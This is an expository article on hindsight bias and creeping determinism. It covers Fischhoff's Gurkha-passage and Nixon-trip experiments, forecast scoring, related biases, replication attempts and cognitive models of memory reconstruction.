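# Hindsight bias and creeping determinism in judging past forecasts

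## What hindsight bias is and how it is measured

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome, after learning it, as more predictable than it was. It is easiest to detect when people have written down a forecast and later have to recall it. In February 1972, just before President Nixon visited China, students in Jerusalem wrote down how likely they thought he was to meet Mao Zedong. The two men did meet. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth later asked the same students to recall their original figures, and compared the answers with the first questionnaires. Students who had thought the meeting unlikely recalled having thought it likely (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, 2016).

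*Hindsight Bias*, a review by Roese and Vohs (2012), describes a hypothetical voter who in August 2008 gives Barack Obama a 60% chance of becoming president. After Obama wins in November, the voter concludes that his chances in August were at least 80%. Unless the voter has since learned something about August that justifies the higher figure, the voter is underestimating how uncertain the outcome was then. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), emphasises that people do not realise how much seeing an event has changed their view of the world, and so they read the changed view back into the time before it.

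### Creeping determinism and the origin of the idea

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints one of the two 1975 papers that began the experimental study of hindsight bias. It uses the name "creeping determinism" for the tendency to see a reported outcome as having been relatively inevitable. The name invites confusion with philosophical determinism, the conscious belief that whatever happens has to happen. A philosophical determinist applies this belief to next year's election as much as to last year's. She can still put a candidate's chances at 40% before the vote, because she doesn't know all the causes already at work. Learning the result gives her no reason to say that, on the same evidence, the chances were really 90%.

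Creeping determinism is the tendency to see an outcome as more inevitable after hearing that it happened, largely without noticing the change. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) explains that this tendency does not go as far as theories of historical inevitability do. In Fischhoff's first experiment, only about 2% of the people told of an outcome gave it a probability of 100%.

Historians noticed the tendency before psychologists measured it. Fischhoff quotes Georges Florovsky, who wrote that "the tendency toward determinism is somehow implied in the method of retrospection itself." He also quotes the economic historian R. H. Tawney, who complained that his colleagues make an existing order look inevitable by emphasizing the forces that won and playing down the ones that lost. Neither man had a way to measure how large the effect was.

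Another source was clinical psychology. In *Why I Do Not Attend Case Conferences*, Meehl (1973) wrote a long, bad-tempered list of the faulty reasoning he had met at meetings where hospital staff discuss a patient. One entry, the "ad hoc fallacy", describes how easily clinicians invent a plausible explanation of why a patient is the way he is once all the evidence is in. Meehl's remedy was to have them make predictions. His remark about clinicians' "exaggerated feeling of having known all along how cases were going to turn out" caught Fischhoff's attention; the wording is Fischhoff's later paraphrase, quoted by Bernstein and colleagues. In *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to his collected papers, Fischhoff credits Meehl's essay with inspiring his dissertation and names Roberta Wohlstetter's study of the attack on Pearl Harbor as a second strong influence.

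The usual account of how Meehl's essay influenced Fischhoff doesn't quite fit the dates. According to Scientific American's *The perils of hindsight judgment*, Fischhoff came across the essay in a university seminar a few years after Meehl published it. But the essay came out in 1973, and the Nixon questionnaires were handed out in classrooms in February 1972. Either the students in the seminar read the essay before publication, or Meehl's influence began after the first data had been collected.

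### The memory design

In a memory design, the same people make a prediction, learn the outcome and then recall their prediction. Fischhoff and Beyth used this design with predictions about Nixon's trips to Peking and Moscow. Before a trip, each student gave a probability from 0 to 100% for each of fifteen possible outcomes, without being told that anyone would ask about these answers again. The researchers gave some students the same list again within about two weeks and others only months later. They asked the students to repeat their original probabilities or, if they couldn't remember them, to give the ones they would have given on the eve of the trip. The researchers had changed the order of the items so that remembering that the last three answers were zeros, for example, would not help.

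The students marked which events they believed had taken place only after handing in this second sheet. This step mattered because hindsight can shift a person's memory only towards what that person believes happened, and the students often disagreed with one another and with the press about what had happened.

Fischhoff and Beyth compared the probability each student recalled giving with the one the student had originally written. A higher recalled figure counted as evidence of the bias if the student believed the event had occurred, and a lower one did if the student believed it had not. They excluded cases where the recalled figure could not shift in the direction of the bias, such as an original 100% for something that then happened.

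Ordinary forgetting can produce the same pattern. A person who wrote 5% and has forgotten it can hardly err except upwards. Later experimenters therefore added control questions, whose answers participants don't learn before recalling their guesses. The classic finding is that people recall their guesses on these questions more accurately, and that their errors fall randomly towards or away from the truth. The bias is the extra shift towards the truth on questions whose answers they have learned. In an example from Bernstein and colleagues, a participant guesses that a piano has 50 keys, learns that it has 88, and then recalls having guessed 80. Researchers report separately how often such shifts occur and how large they are.

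This design detects no bias in someone who remembers her 30% perfectly, even if she is now convinced that the outcome was bound to happen. The 1972 instructions also didn't separate recall from guesswork, so a shifted figure might be a false memory or a fresh estimate. People also drop out between the two sessions. Only 53% of the students who had filled in the first questionnaire were in class for the second, and the researchers had to post it to the rest. The results are also difficult to apply outside the laboratory. According to Roese and Vohs, people who think harder about their first answer recall it better and show less bias, so writing down a number for a researcher may give some protection that people who held only a vague opinion don't have.

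### The hypothetical design

The hypothetical design compares people who know the outcome but answer as if they did not with people who do not know it, so it needs no earlier prediction. In Fischhoff's version, everyone read a passage of about 150 words on an obscure event, such as the war of 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The four possible endings were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage and divided 100% probability among the endings. The other groups read an extra sentence reporting one of the four endings as what had really happened, and were told to answer as they would have without knowing it.

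Each of these four groups read a different ending, so three of them read a false one. If only the true ending had been used, a sceptic could say that learning it had merely helped readers see what the passage really supported. The false endings answer this objection, because the same passage cannot support four incompatible endings.

The experimenter compares the average probability given to an ending by people who were told it happened with the average given by people who were not told the outcome. If the informed readers could set their knowledge aside, the two averages would agree apart from chance. In Fischhoff's data they differed, and telling informed readers to ignore the outcome did little to reduce the difference. Roese and Vohs describe the same design with a football match that both groups watch but only one group sees to the end. Other researchers ask participants to estimate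 what an uninformed peer would answer, instead of what they themselves would have answered without knowing the outcome.

The instruction to ignore the outcome helps show that hindsight bias is an error. Fischhoff also ran an experiment without it, in which informed readers judged the probabilities in light of the passage. That comparison shows that outcome knowledge changes judgment, but not by itself that the change is a mistake, since people may properly learn something from how a matter turned out. When informed readers are instead asked what they would have thought without knowing the outcome, and their answers differ from those of uninformed readers, they have misjudged what they would have thought.

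The drawback of a hypothetical design is that no participant has an earlier opinion on record. The bias appears only as a difference between groups, so the experimenter cannot identify any one participant as biased. A participant who says she would have answered "88 keys" may be right, because some people do know how many keys a piano has. The method also depends on the groups being alike. Random assignment normally ensures this, but Fischhoff borrowed the uninformed group for his "ignore" experiment from the experiment before it, which is a weaker comparison than a random split of one class. Because participants give no first answer, the design also cannot test their memory of one.

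### Memory distortion, inevitability and foreseeability

Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias*, observe that two findings, each measured in its own way, have dominated the literature: people assign higher probabilities to events after learning that they happened, and they misremember their own earlier judgments. Researchers long treated these findings as two views of the same phenomenon. More recent work divides hindsight bias into three components, each of which Roese and Vohs illustrate with a sentence. Memory distortion is recalling one's earlier prediction as closer to the outcome than it was ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is the belief that the outcome had to happen, given the circumstances ("It had to happen"). Foreseeability is the belief that one knew, or could have known, the outcome in advance ("I knew it would happen").

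Each component requires different evidence. Researchers can check the claim "I said it would happen" against the written record. To measure inevitability, they ask how far people agree with statements such as "Under the given circumstances, no different outcome was possible", or use either of the two designs with a question about the event itself. To measure foreseeability, they ask whether, for example, a stock's performance was easily predictable at the time of purchase. A person can believe an event was inevitable without believing it was foreseeable. After a bank collapses, a depositor may think that its debts made the collapse certain but that nobody outside the boardroom could have known about them. Roese and Vohs arrange the components as levels, with memory at the bottom and foreseeability at the top, though they call the evidence for this arrangement sparse.

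### Scoring probability forecasts

Both designs, and any later attempt to judge a forecaster, work best with numerical estimates. A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. One dry day does not prove that forecast wrong, but over many forecasts one can check calibration, the agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of ten events and seven happen, her forecasts are well calibrated. If only four happen, she was overconfident.

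The Brier score puts a number on each forecast. For a yes-or-no event it is the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

(*p* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better. The forecaster who gave 70% to each of ten events, seven of which happened, scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 on each of those seven and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 on each of the other three, an average of 0.21. Someone who answered 50% every time would average 0.25. A rival who gave 90% to the seven events that happened and 20% to the three that did not would average 0.019. Her calibration is slightly worse, because all the events she gave 90% happened and none of those she gave 20% did. Her Brier score is still much lower because she was better at telling the two sorts of event apart, which calibration alone does not measure.

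Hindsight bias distorts this calculation when a forecaster works from memory. Suppose she gave a 30% probability to an event that then happened, for a score of 0.49. If she remembers having said 60%, she will calculate her score as 0.16, so a fairly ordinary memory error removes two thirds of the penalty.

### Outcome bias and the curse of knowledge

Bernstein and colleagues list outcome bias and the curse of knowledge among the "aliases" of hindsight bias, though they acknowledge that some authors treat them as distinct. All three involve a failure to set aside privileged information. The distinction is still useful for judging forecasts because the biases call for different corrections.

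Outcome bias, which Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described in 1988, is judging the quality of a decision or forecast by its result instead of by the information available when it was made. If a surgeon recommends an operation with a 5% risk of death and the patient dies, a reviewer who now says the risk was plainly much higher than 5% shows hindsight bias. A reviewer who accepts the 5% figure and agrees that the operation was the patient's best chance, but still marks the surgeon down because the patient died, shows outcome bias. Correcting the reviewer's estimate of the risk would not remove this second bias, because the reviewer already accepts the right figure. Readers show outcome bias when they declare a forecaster wrong because a single event given a 20% chance happened.

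Hindsight bias and outcome bias are hard to separate in practice. Bernstein and colleagues open with the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila, which killed about 300 people. Six days earlier, a panel had concluded that nobody could predict a major earthquake there. An Italian court sentenced the panel's members to six years in prison for failing to warn the public, though an appeal court later acquitted the scientists among them. Bernstein and colleagues treat the conviction as a probable case of hindsight bias because the court thought the panel should have known more than it did. But the court could have reached the same verdict through outcome bias if it had accepted that the earthquake was unforeseeable and convicted the panel because so many people had died.

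The curse of knowledge is a term from a 1989 paper by the economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber. It refers to the difficulty that better-informed people have in setting aside what they know when they estimate what less-informed people think. It can occur without any outcome to look back on, as when a teacher overrates the clarity of her own lesson. It coincides with hindsight bias when the extra information is an outcome and the less-informed person had to judge before it occurred. This is the case when a critic who knows what came next reads an old forecast and wonders how its author could have missed it.

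## How knowing the outcome changes judged probability

Fischhoff's students read a passage about the war between the British and the Gurkhas from a history book, *The Age of Reform*. Hastings, the governor-general of India, began a campaign in November 1814 to stop Gurkha raids on the northern frontier of Bengal "once and for all". The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the country suited their way of fighting. The older British commanders were used to the plains, where enemies ran away from a determined attack, and in the mountains they had trouble even finding the enemy. Heat and cold wore down the soldiers and transport animals, and the officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Just one general escaped these minor defeats. The British eventually won, but a reader who knows only the passage could make a fair case for either side winning or for a stalemate.

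Fischhoff used this passage in three experiments, each with a different question. In Experiment 1, he asked how likely each ending was, given the passage. In Experiment 2, he asked people who had read an ending to answer as they would have without knowing it. In Experiment 3, he asked people to guess the answers of other students who had not known the ending. Each cell of the table gives the mean probability assigned to an ending, first by people who read no ending and then by people who read that this one had happened.

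| Reported ending | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% → 57.2% | 29.4% → 29.8% | 26.4% → 39.4% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% → 38.4% | 23.5% → 21.7% | 24.5% → 42.6% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% → 48.0% | 34.7% → 31.9% | 29.5% → 26.6% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% → 27.0% | 12.4% → 21.2% | 19.5% → 26.2% |

### Judging the outcome in the light of the passage

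The figures for Experiment 1 come from 100 English-speaking students in Jerusalem, twenty in each group. Every ending looked more probable to the group that believed it had happened. Each student's four probabilities had to add up to 100%, but the four informed groups' figures for the endings they had read add up to about 171%.

Fischhoff repeated the experiment with a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and with two psychotherapy cases, known as Mrs Dewar and George. He also ran the Gurkha passage in Hebrew and gave the Atlanta passage to two classes, one with training in statistics and one without. Across the six runs, each with four endings, the informed group gave the reported ending a higher mean probability than the uninformed group did in all 24 comparisons, and 22 of the differences were statistically significant on their own. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points. The 23.4-point rise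 for a British victory was the largest of the 24, so it is not typical. Not everyone shifted, but slightly over 70% of the informed readers gave the reported ending a higher probability than the uninformed average, compared with about half expected if the report had no effect.

Fischhoff also expressed these judgments as odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The odds of a British victory rose from about 0.51 to about 1.34, a factor of 2.6. Across all 24 endings, the factor ranged from 1.2 to 3.5 and averaged 1.96. He concluded that reporting an outcome roughly doubles its perceived likelihood, though strictly only the odds double. Doubling the odds raises a 34% chance to about 51% and a 10% chance to about 18%.

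The factor tended to be larger for endings that uninformed readers had thought unlikely, and Fischhoff concluded that unlikely reports have the greatest impact. Part of this pattern may be an artefact of the arithmetic, because the uninformed readers' odds are used both to measure how unlikely an ending seemed and to divide the informed readers' odds. If a small uninformed group happens to give an ending too low a probability, the ending will look both more surprising and more strongly affected by the report.

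The readers also rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each of the twelve facts in the passage had been to the outcome. Which facts they found relevant depended on the ending, but informed readers did not find the facts more relevant in general. Among the Hebrew-speaking students, those who read no ending gave an average rating of 4.28 to the fact that the officers learned caution after sharp reverses. Those who believed that the British had won rated it 5.78, perhaps because the early defeats now looked like the lessons that made victory possible. Those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it only 4.11, but they found the remark that the campaign was not glorious more relevant than uninformed readers did (5.89 against 4.50).

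These ratings help explain why the higher probabilities could feel justified. A reader who now thinks the sharp reverses mattered a great deal can reread the passage in good faith and find strong support for a British victory. Informed readers may also have drawn more on what they knew from outside the passage. In the two runs where Fischhoff asked about this, they reported relying less on the passage, relative to their general knowledge, than uninformed readers did. He suggested that knowing what happened may help people see where to look for reasons and which to accept.

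### Trying to ignore the outcome

Experiment 2 tested whether people knew how much the reported outcome had changed their judgments. Eighty students in an introductory statistics class at the University of the Negev read about all four events, each with a reported outcome, and tried to answer as if they had not read the outcome.

In 13 of the 16 comparisons, the reported ending still received a higher probability than uninformed readers had given it in Experiment 1. The average difference across all 16 was 9.2 points, slightly but not significantly less than the 10.8 points in Experiment 1. Fischhoff also compared the complete sets of four probabilities. In 14 of 16 cases, the answers of readers trying to ignore an ending were closer to those of readers free to use it than to those of readers who had never read it.

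The Gurkha passage provides the weakest evidence in this experiment. The judged probability of a British victory rose by only 0.4 of a point and the probabilities of two other endings fell, so the average rise across the four endings was about one point. Fischhoff saw no apparent reason for this other than sampling error. That is plausible with 15 to 20 readers in a group, but the striking 57.2% in Experiment 1 also comes from only twenty people. The evidence for the effect in Experiment 2 comes mostly from the two psychotherapy cases, where all eight endings rose by between 9 and about 18 points. Three of the four endings of the Atlanta passage also rose. The 16 comparisons are not independent, because the same eighty students supplied all the informed answers.

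The students were no better at setting aside their new view of the facts. Those who tried to ignore a British victory believed they would have seen the importance of the officers' sharp reverses even without knowing the outcome. For each event, the students' relevance ratings depended strongly on which ending they had been asked to ignore.

Another of Fischhoff's counts is less convincing. For each fact and each ending, he checked whether the ratings in Experiments 1 and 2 had moved in the same direction from the uninformed rating. They had done so in 128 of 184 cases, and he tested this against an expected count of half, or 92. But both movements are measured from the same uninformed rating. If three ratings differ only by luck, the uninformed one will be the highest or lowest about two thirds of the time, and the other two will then appear to have moved together. Luck alone would therefore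 produce about 123 such cases.

### Guessing what other people thought

In Experiment 3, Fischhoff asked the same question about other people. He told 94 students in an intermediate statistics class that social science students at other Israeli universities had already judged these events, and asked them to guess those students' answers. Some of the 94 read no ending, while the others read one along with a note that the students at the other universities had not known it.

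Participants estimated the probability that uninformed students had given each ending. In 14 of 16 comparisons, those who knew the ending gave higher estimates than those who did not. The average difference was 8.7 points. This time, the uninformed group came from the same class rather than from an earlier experiment. The effect appeared again for the Gurkha passage, where estimates were higher for three of the four endings.

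The people who read no ending guessed well, differing by an average of only 3.5 points from the probabilities that uninformed students had given in Experiment 1. So a general inability to guess what their peers think can't explain the informed students' errors. Fischhoff proposed that people guess what others thought by asking what they themselves would have thought, so anyone who misjudges her own uninformed view will misjudge other people's views in the same direction. Of the three experiments, this one is closest to the situation of a critic reading an old forecast.

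### Attempts to repeat the experiment

Many later experiments have used Fischhoff's designs, but few researchers have tried to repeat the original study with the same materials. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, an online register of replications, lists three attempts for the 1975 paper, which it titles *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. It counts one as a success and two as failures.

The successful attempt was *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021), which repeated Experiment 2 with 890 participants and found an average effect of *d* = 0.60. *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. If the answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.60 means that a randomly chosen informed person gives the reported ending a higher probability than a randomly chosen uninformed person about 66% of the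 time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study of Fischhoff (1975)*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between informed and uninformed judgments. An exploratory analysis pooling all the comparisons gave *d* = 0.12, which means that an informed judgment would be higher than an uninformed one about 53 times in 100. They report a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37, but an estimate normally falls near the middle of its interval, so one of the figures may be a misprint. If the interval is right, it excludes both zero and the 0.60 that Chen and colleagues found, which would make the bias in Brazil weak but not absent.

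The other recorded failure, Pinto (2024), may come from the same project as Seda and colleagues. *Inaction Inertia Effect* (Borborema, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026), a replication of a different finding, lists a co-author as Leonardo Restani Seda Pinto, and the journal's page for that paper lists him as Leonardo Seda. Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues both added questions about depressive symptoms to Fischhoff's experiment and report their main result in almost the same words. This does not prove that they used the same participants, but unless they turn out to have used different ones, it is safer to count one Brazilian failure than two independent ones.

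The Brazilian result probably isn't due to having too few participants. If the 431 people were divided evenly among one uninformed and four informed groups, each group had about 86 members. A single comparison between groups of that size would detect a true effect of 0.60 about 97% of the time, but a true effect of 0.12 only about 12% of the time. So the separate comparisons could easily have missed a very small bias, but they should have detected one as large as Chen and colleagues found.

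Differences in language and materials are a more likely explanation. Chen and colleagues describe their experiments as very close replications, whereas the Brazilian researchers planned to adapt the original texts for local readers and collect answers through an online form. A translation can change how well a passage supports each ending. In any such questionnaire, people who skim past the one sentence that reports the ending can't be biased by it. Neither set of results shows that either of these things happened, and the effect may instead vary between populations.

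Both teams repeated Experiment 2, so a failure to replicate could have two explanations. The reported endings may never have changed the Brazilian readers' judgments, or they may have done so until the readers were asked to set the endings aside and managed to. The second explanation would contradict Fischhoff's claim that people cannot do this. To tell the two apart, a replication would need an additional group that reads the ending and is free to use it, as in Experiment 1.

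Chen and colleagues also repeated an experiment from Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. In the original, people read descriptions of scientific experiments, and those who had learned a result judged it more likely to recur if the experiment were run again. Chen and colleagues call this a prospective judgment because it concerns a future result. With 608 participants, they found an effect of *d* = 0.40. This suggests that outcome knowledge affects more than people's views of the past, though some increase is reasonable here because one result is evidence about the next.

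### The average effect and Fischhoff's present view

In two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, the average effect falls between the Brazilian figure and that of Chen and colleagues. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely, which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) found an average *d* of 0.39. With effects of this size, and on the same bell-curve assumption, an informed person would give a higher figure than an uninformed person about 60 times in 100.

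These averages combine memory and hypothetical designs, and very different kinds of questions, so they don't predict the result of repeating Experiment 2. They may also be too high, because researchers are less likely to publish an experiment that finds no effect, and a meta-analysis can include only the unpublished studies that its authors manage to obtain. Seda and colleagues' result deserves to be taken seriously because they registered their study in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis afterwards to get a welcome result. However, their paper is a preprint, and its result conflicts with that of a study with twice as many participants. On this evidence, outcome knowledge usually raises judged probability by a modest amount, but the size of the rise in any particular setting is hard to predict.

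Fischhoff still regards the bias as well established. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* he writes that later studies have found it in many experimental and real-world settings. He treats it as a form of overconfidence in which people underestimate how much they have to learn. He also thinks it leads people to unfairly blame themselves and others for not knowing things that only the outcome revealed.

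Fischhoff is pessimistic about simple remedies. In a 1977 follow-up experiment, he told participants about the bias and asked them to avoid it, but it persisted, according to the later work *I knew it all along*. In 2025, he concluded that warnings have no discernible effect. He is more hopeful about methods that help people reconstruct how things looked before the event, though he claims only that these might help.

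## How people misremember their own predictions

The students whom Fischhoff and Beyth questioned about President Nixon's 1972 trips had their own forecasts to remember, unlike the readers of the Gurkha passage.

### What the students recalled

The fifteen outcomes listed for each trip ranged widely in probability. Besides the meeting with Mao, the China list included Nixon announcing that the trip had been a success and a permanent American mission in Peking without diplomatic recognition. The Soviet list included a joint space programme and the arrest of a group of Soviet Jews trying to speak to Nixon.

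One class made its predictions about China on 20 February and had to recall them, without warning, on 5 March. Another class predicted on the same day but recalled in June, when only 41 of the original 87 students took part. A third group predicted the results of the Soviet trip and was asked to recall those predictions by post nearly eight months later, in about mid-October; 23 of its 52 students replied. Dropout alone can't create a shift in memory, because the study compares each remaining student's recalled predictions with her original ones. But nobody knows whether the students who dropped out remembered better or worse, so the proportions below are rough.

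For each student, Fischhoff and Beyth counted how many recalled probabilities had moved in the direction of hindsight bias and how many had moved against it. For events that the students believed had happened, 74 students more often recalled a higher probability than they had given, and 26 more often recalled a lower one. The count leaves out students whose shifts were evenly balanced and treats a shift of five points the same as one of fifty.

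The effect was much weaker for events that the students believed had not happened. Only 57% of the students mostly recalled lower probabilities than they had given, which is close enough to half that it could be due to chance. Fischhoff and Beyth had not expected this difference. They suggested, among other reasons, that people may pay less attention to something that fails to happen. They also suggested that because observers had expected more from Nixon's trips than came of them, some students may have remembered being surprised that an event did not occur.

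They also suggest that students may have forgotten their earlier doubt about whether the trips would happen. In February Nixon could still have cancelled, which would have ruled out every outcome on the list. If students forgot this once the trips had taken place, they could have recalled higher probabilities for all the outcomes. That would strengthen the apparent bias for events that happened and hide it for events that did not.

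Longer delays seemed to increase the bias for events that happened. After two weeks, 67% of students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had, compared with 84% in the groups with longer delays. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the longer-delay figure counts one class twice, once for each trip. For events that had not happened, the bias seemed to be smaller after longer delays.

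### The two fitted lines

Fischhoff and Beyth also took all the events to which students had originally given a particular probability *p*, and found the median probability that students recalled giving them. They then fitted one straight line to the medians for events that students believed had happened and another to the medians for the rest. With all figures in per cent, the lines are:

Events believed to have happened: recalled probability = 54 + 0.37*p*

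Events believed not to have happened: recalled probability = 7 + 0.63*p*

The first number in each equation, the intercept, is the recalled probability the line gives for an event originally given 0%. The second, the slope, is how many points the recalled probability rises for each extra point in the original. Perfect memory would give an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The slope of 0.37 means that when two events both happened, students remembered predictions originally 10 points apart as less than 4 points apart.

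If a student originally gave an event 20% and believes it happened, the first line gives a recalled probability of about 61%. If she believes it did not happen, the second line gives about 20%, almost exactly her original estimate. For an original 80%, the figures are about 84% and 57%. So the largest errors are for unlikely events that happened and likely events that did not, where the forecast was furthest from the outcome.

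The lines exaggerate how precise the data are. Some of the medians come from five or fewer judgments, and a line through medians doesn't show how any individual student answered. Random variation in the students' answers would also produce part of the gap between the lines. If a student wrote 10% partly on a whim, her second answer would probably be closer to her general view of such events. The students predicted fairly well, so this general view would tend to be higher for events that happened.

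If unreliability alone explained the gap, each line would match perfect memory at about the average original prediction for its group of events. Fischhoff and Beyth do not report these averages, but they would have been roughly 70% for events that happened and 30% for those that did not if the students had used the whole scale fairly evenly and been well calibrated. The lines match perfect memory at about 86% and 19%. Both points are further from 50% than the estimated averages, as hindsight bias would make them, so unreliability probably explains only some of the gap.

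These errors made the past look less surprising than it had been. As far as the students knew, 10% of the events they had originally given a 0% chance happened, as did 16% of those they had given 5%. But very few of the events they remembered giving less than 30% had happened. A forecaster who relied on such memories would see little reason to change her methods.

### People who had made no prediction

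Some students came only to the second session and so had missed the first questionnaire. Fischhoff and Beyth asked them what probabilities they would have given on the eve of the trip, and compared their answers with the median predictions of the students who had answered beforehand. They collected 64 sets of answers for the China trip and 27 for the Soviet trip.

These students showed much the same pattern. About two thirds mostly gave higher figures than the earlier medians for events they believed had happened, and slightly over half gave lower figures for events they believed had not. Fischhoff and Beyth saw little evidence that stating a prediction protects people from the bias. This comparison is less sensitive than comparing a student's own two answers, because a student who gives a high figure may have thought the event likely beforehand.

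These students had no earlier answer to forget, so damage to the memory of a prediction can't explain their errors. They had to work out an answer while knowing what had happened, much as students who had forgotten their predictions did.

### Retrieving an old answer or rebuilding it

In the usual account, a person asked to recall an old answer first tries to retrieve it. If she can't, she rebuilds it by working out what she probably said. Groß and Bayen (2016), in *Effects of dysphoria and induced negative mood on the processes underlying hindsight*, use the example of a participant who guesses that Agatha Christie wrote 54 detective stories and later reads that the number is 66. She shows no bias if she retrieves her original answer, but if she has to rebuild it, she may say 58.

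Learning the correct answer can make people's old answers harder to retrieve, which researchers call recollection bias. It can also pull the answers people rebuild when they can't remember the originals towards the truth, which researchers call reconstruction bias. Recollection bias increases the number of answers that people have to rebuild, but it doesn't shift an answer by itself.

Fischhoff originally proposed that people absorb an outcome into their knowledge immediately and without noticing, which would make their earlier view hard to recover. But Bernstein and colleagues cite experiments in which the bias disappeared after researchers discredited the correct answer participants had been given. If the new information had permanently replaced the old answer, discrediting it should not have brought the old answer back.

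Another possibility is that the original guess and the correct answer both remain in memory, and the stronger one has more influence. Hell and colleagues, who proposed this in 1988, found less bias when people recalled their guesses a week after learning the correct answer than when they did so immediately. People probably forgot different things in the two experiments, which could explain why the longer delays in the Nixon study seem to contradict this result. A week after reading a trivia answer, people may have forgotten it. The students in Israel were unlikely to forget that Nixon had met Mao, but they had months to forget the percentages they had given.

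### The multinomial model

A recalled answer of 58 doesn't reveal which process produced it. Erdfelder and Buchner (1998), in *Decomposing the hindsight bias*, introduced a statistical model that estimates how often each process occurs. It belongs to a family called multinomial processing tree models, which treat every response as the end of one of several branching paths and estimate the probability of each branch. Three of its probabilities matter most:

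- *r*<sub>C</sub> is the probability of retrieving the old answer on a control question, for which the person has not seen the correct answer.
- *r*<sub>E</sub> is the same probability on an experimental question, for which the person has seen the correct answer.
- *b* is the probability that a person who has seen the correct answer, and fails to retrieve her own, rebuilds it with a bias towards the correct one.

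Recollection bias is *r*<sub>C</sub> − *r*<sub>E</sub>, the probability of recalling the old answer to a control question minus the probability for an experimental question. A person who fails to recall the old answer to an experimental question has probability *b* of reconstructing it with a bias, so the overall probability of a biased answer is (1 − *r*<sub>E</sub>) × *b*.

Suppose that *r*<sub>C</sub> is 0.45, *r*<sub>E</sub> is 0.40 and *b* is 0.40. The model then predicts these results for 100 questions of each kind:

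| | Retrieved | Rebuilt without bias | Rebuilt with bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer not shown | 45 | 55 | 0 |
| Correct answer shown | 40 | 36 | 24 |

If seeing the correct answer had not made retrieval harder, people would have had to rebuild 55 answers instead of 60, and 40% of those 55, or 22, would have been biased. Recollection bias therefore adds only two biased answers.

Researchers can't observe these paths directly, so they estimate the probabilities from the order of the original, correct and recalled figures. The original is either above or below the correct answer, and in each case the recalled figure can match one of them, lie between them, or lie above or below both. This makes ten possible orders for each of the two kinds of question, and the full model uses thirteen parameters to account for how often each of the twenty occurs. Because the model uses only the order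 of the figures, *b* measures how often rebuilding is biased but not how far the answers move. In the Agatha Christie example, recalling 55 and recalling 65 would count the same.

Groß and Bayen applied the model to 142 female students in Düsseldorf, who each answered 60 difficult questions and tried to recall their answers about 20 minutes later. Students in a neutral mood retrieved about 45% of their answers to control questions and had a *b* of 0.36. Students put in a sad mood by the researchers had the same *b*, while 19 students with depressive symptoms had a *b* of 0.51. This difference was only just significant and the group was very small, so the result needs to be replicated. The neutral group showed a small but statistically significant recollection bias, but neither the sad nor the depressive group showed a significant one.

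The model also revealed a difference between the groups that a simpler measure did not. Researchers often calculate how far a recalled answer has moved as a percentage of the distance from the original answer to the correct one. Moving from 54 to 58 when the truth is 66 is a shift of 33%. Groß and Bayen took each student's median shift on questions with the correct answer shown. These medians averaged only about 4% to 7%, and the groups did not differ significantly. Students retrieved many of their original answers unchanged, so a low median can hide large shifts among the answers they rebuilt.

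Coolin, Erdfelder and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining individual differences in cognitive processes underlying hindsight bias*, report that recent applications of the model found older adults more susceptible than younger ones to both recollection and reconstruction bias. Pohl, Bayen and colleagues (2018), in *Age Differences in Processes Underlying Hindsight Bias*, consider another process, in which people adopt the correct answer as their own earlier one. In the Agatha Christie example, the participant would claim to have said 66. According to Groß and Bayen, recollection bias is generally small, and some studies do not find it at all. Most of the bias therefore seems to come from reconstruction, but the multinomial model doesn't explain why reconstructed answers move towards the truth.

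### Anchoring on the outcome

The simplest explanation is anchoring, in which people start from a number already in mind and adjust it too little. Someone who guessed that the Eiffel Tower was 100 metres high, and then learned that it is 324, might try to recall her guess by starting at 324, adjusting down because she remembers guessing much lower, and stopping at 200. Fischhoff and Beyth described two ways this could happen with a probability. A student could start with how likely the event seems now and adjust downwards, or she could try to return to her earlier state of mind and estimate the probability again, but only partly succeed in returning to it.

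Anchoring explains why remembered predictions shift towards the outcome, often only part of the way, but not why a person stops at 200 instead of 120. If people adjust gradually from an anchor, those with less time should end up closer to it. Rebholz, Seida and Papenmeier recently tested this in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, and their four studies, with 898 participants, failed to confirm it. The studies concerned anchoring in general, not memory for predictions, so people may still start from the outcome when they rebuild an answer, even if they don't move away from it step by step.

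### SARA and selective activation

Pohl and Eisenhauer (1997) proposed a more detailed explanation and developed it further with Oliver Hardt in 2003. Their computer model, SARA (Selective Activation and Reconstructive Anchoring), simulates a person answering a question by sampling related information from memory. Some information comes to mind more easily than other information, depending on how strongly it is linked to whatever the person is thinking about.

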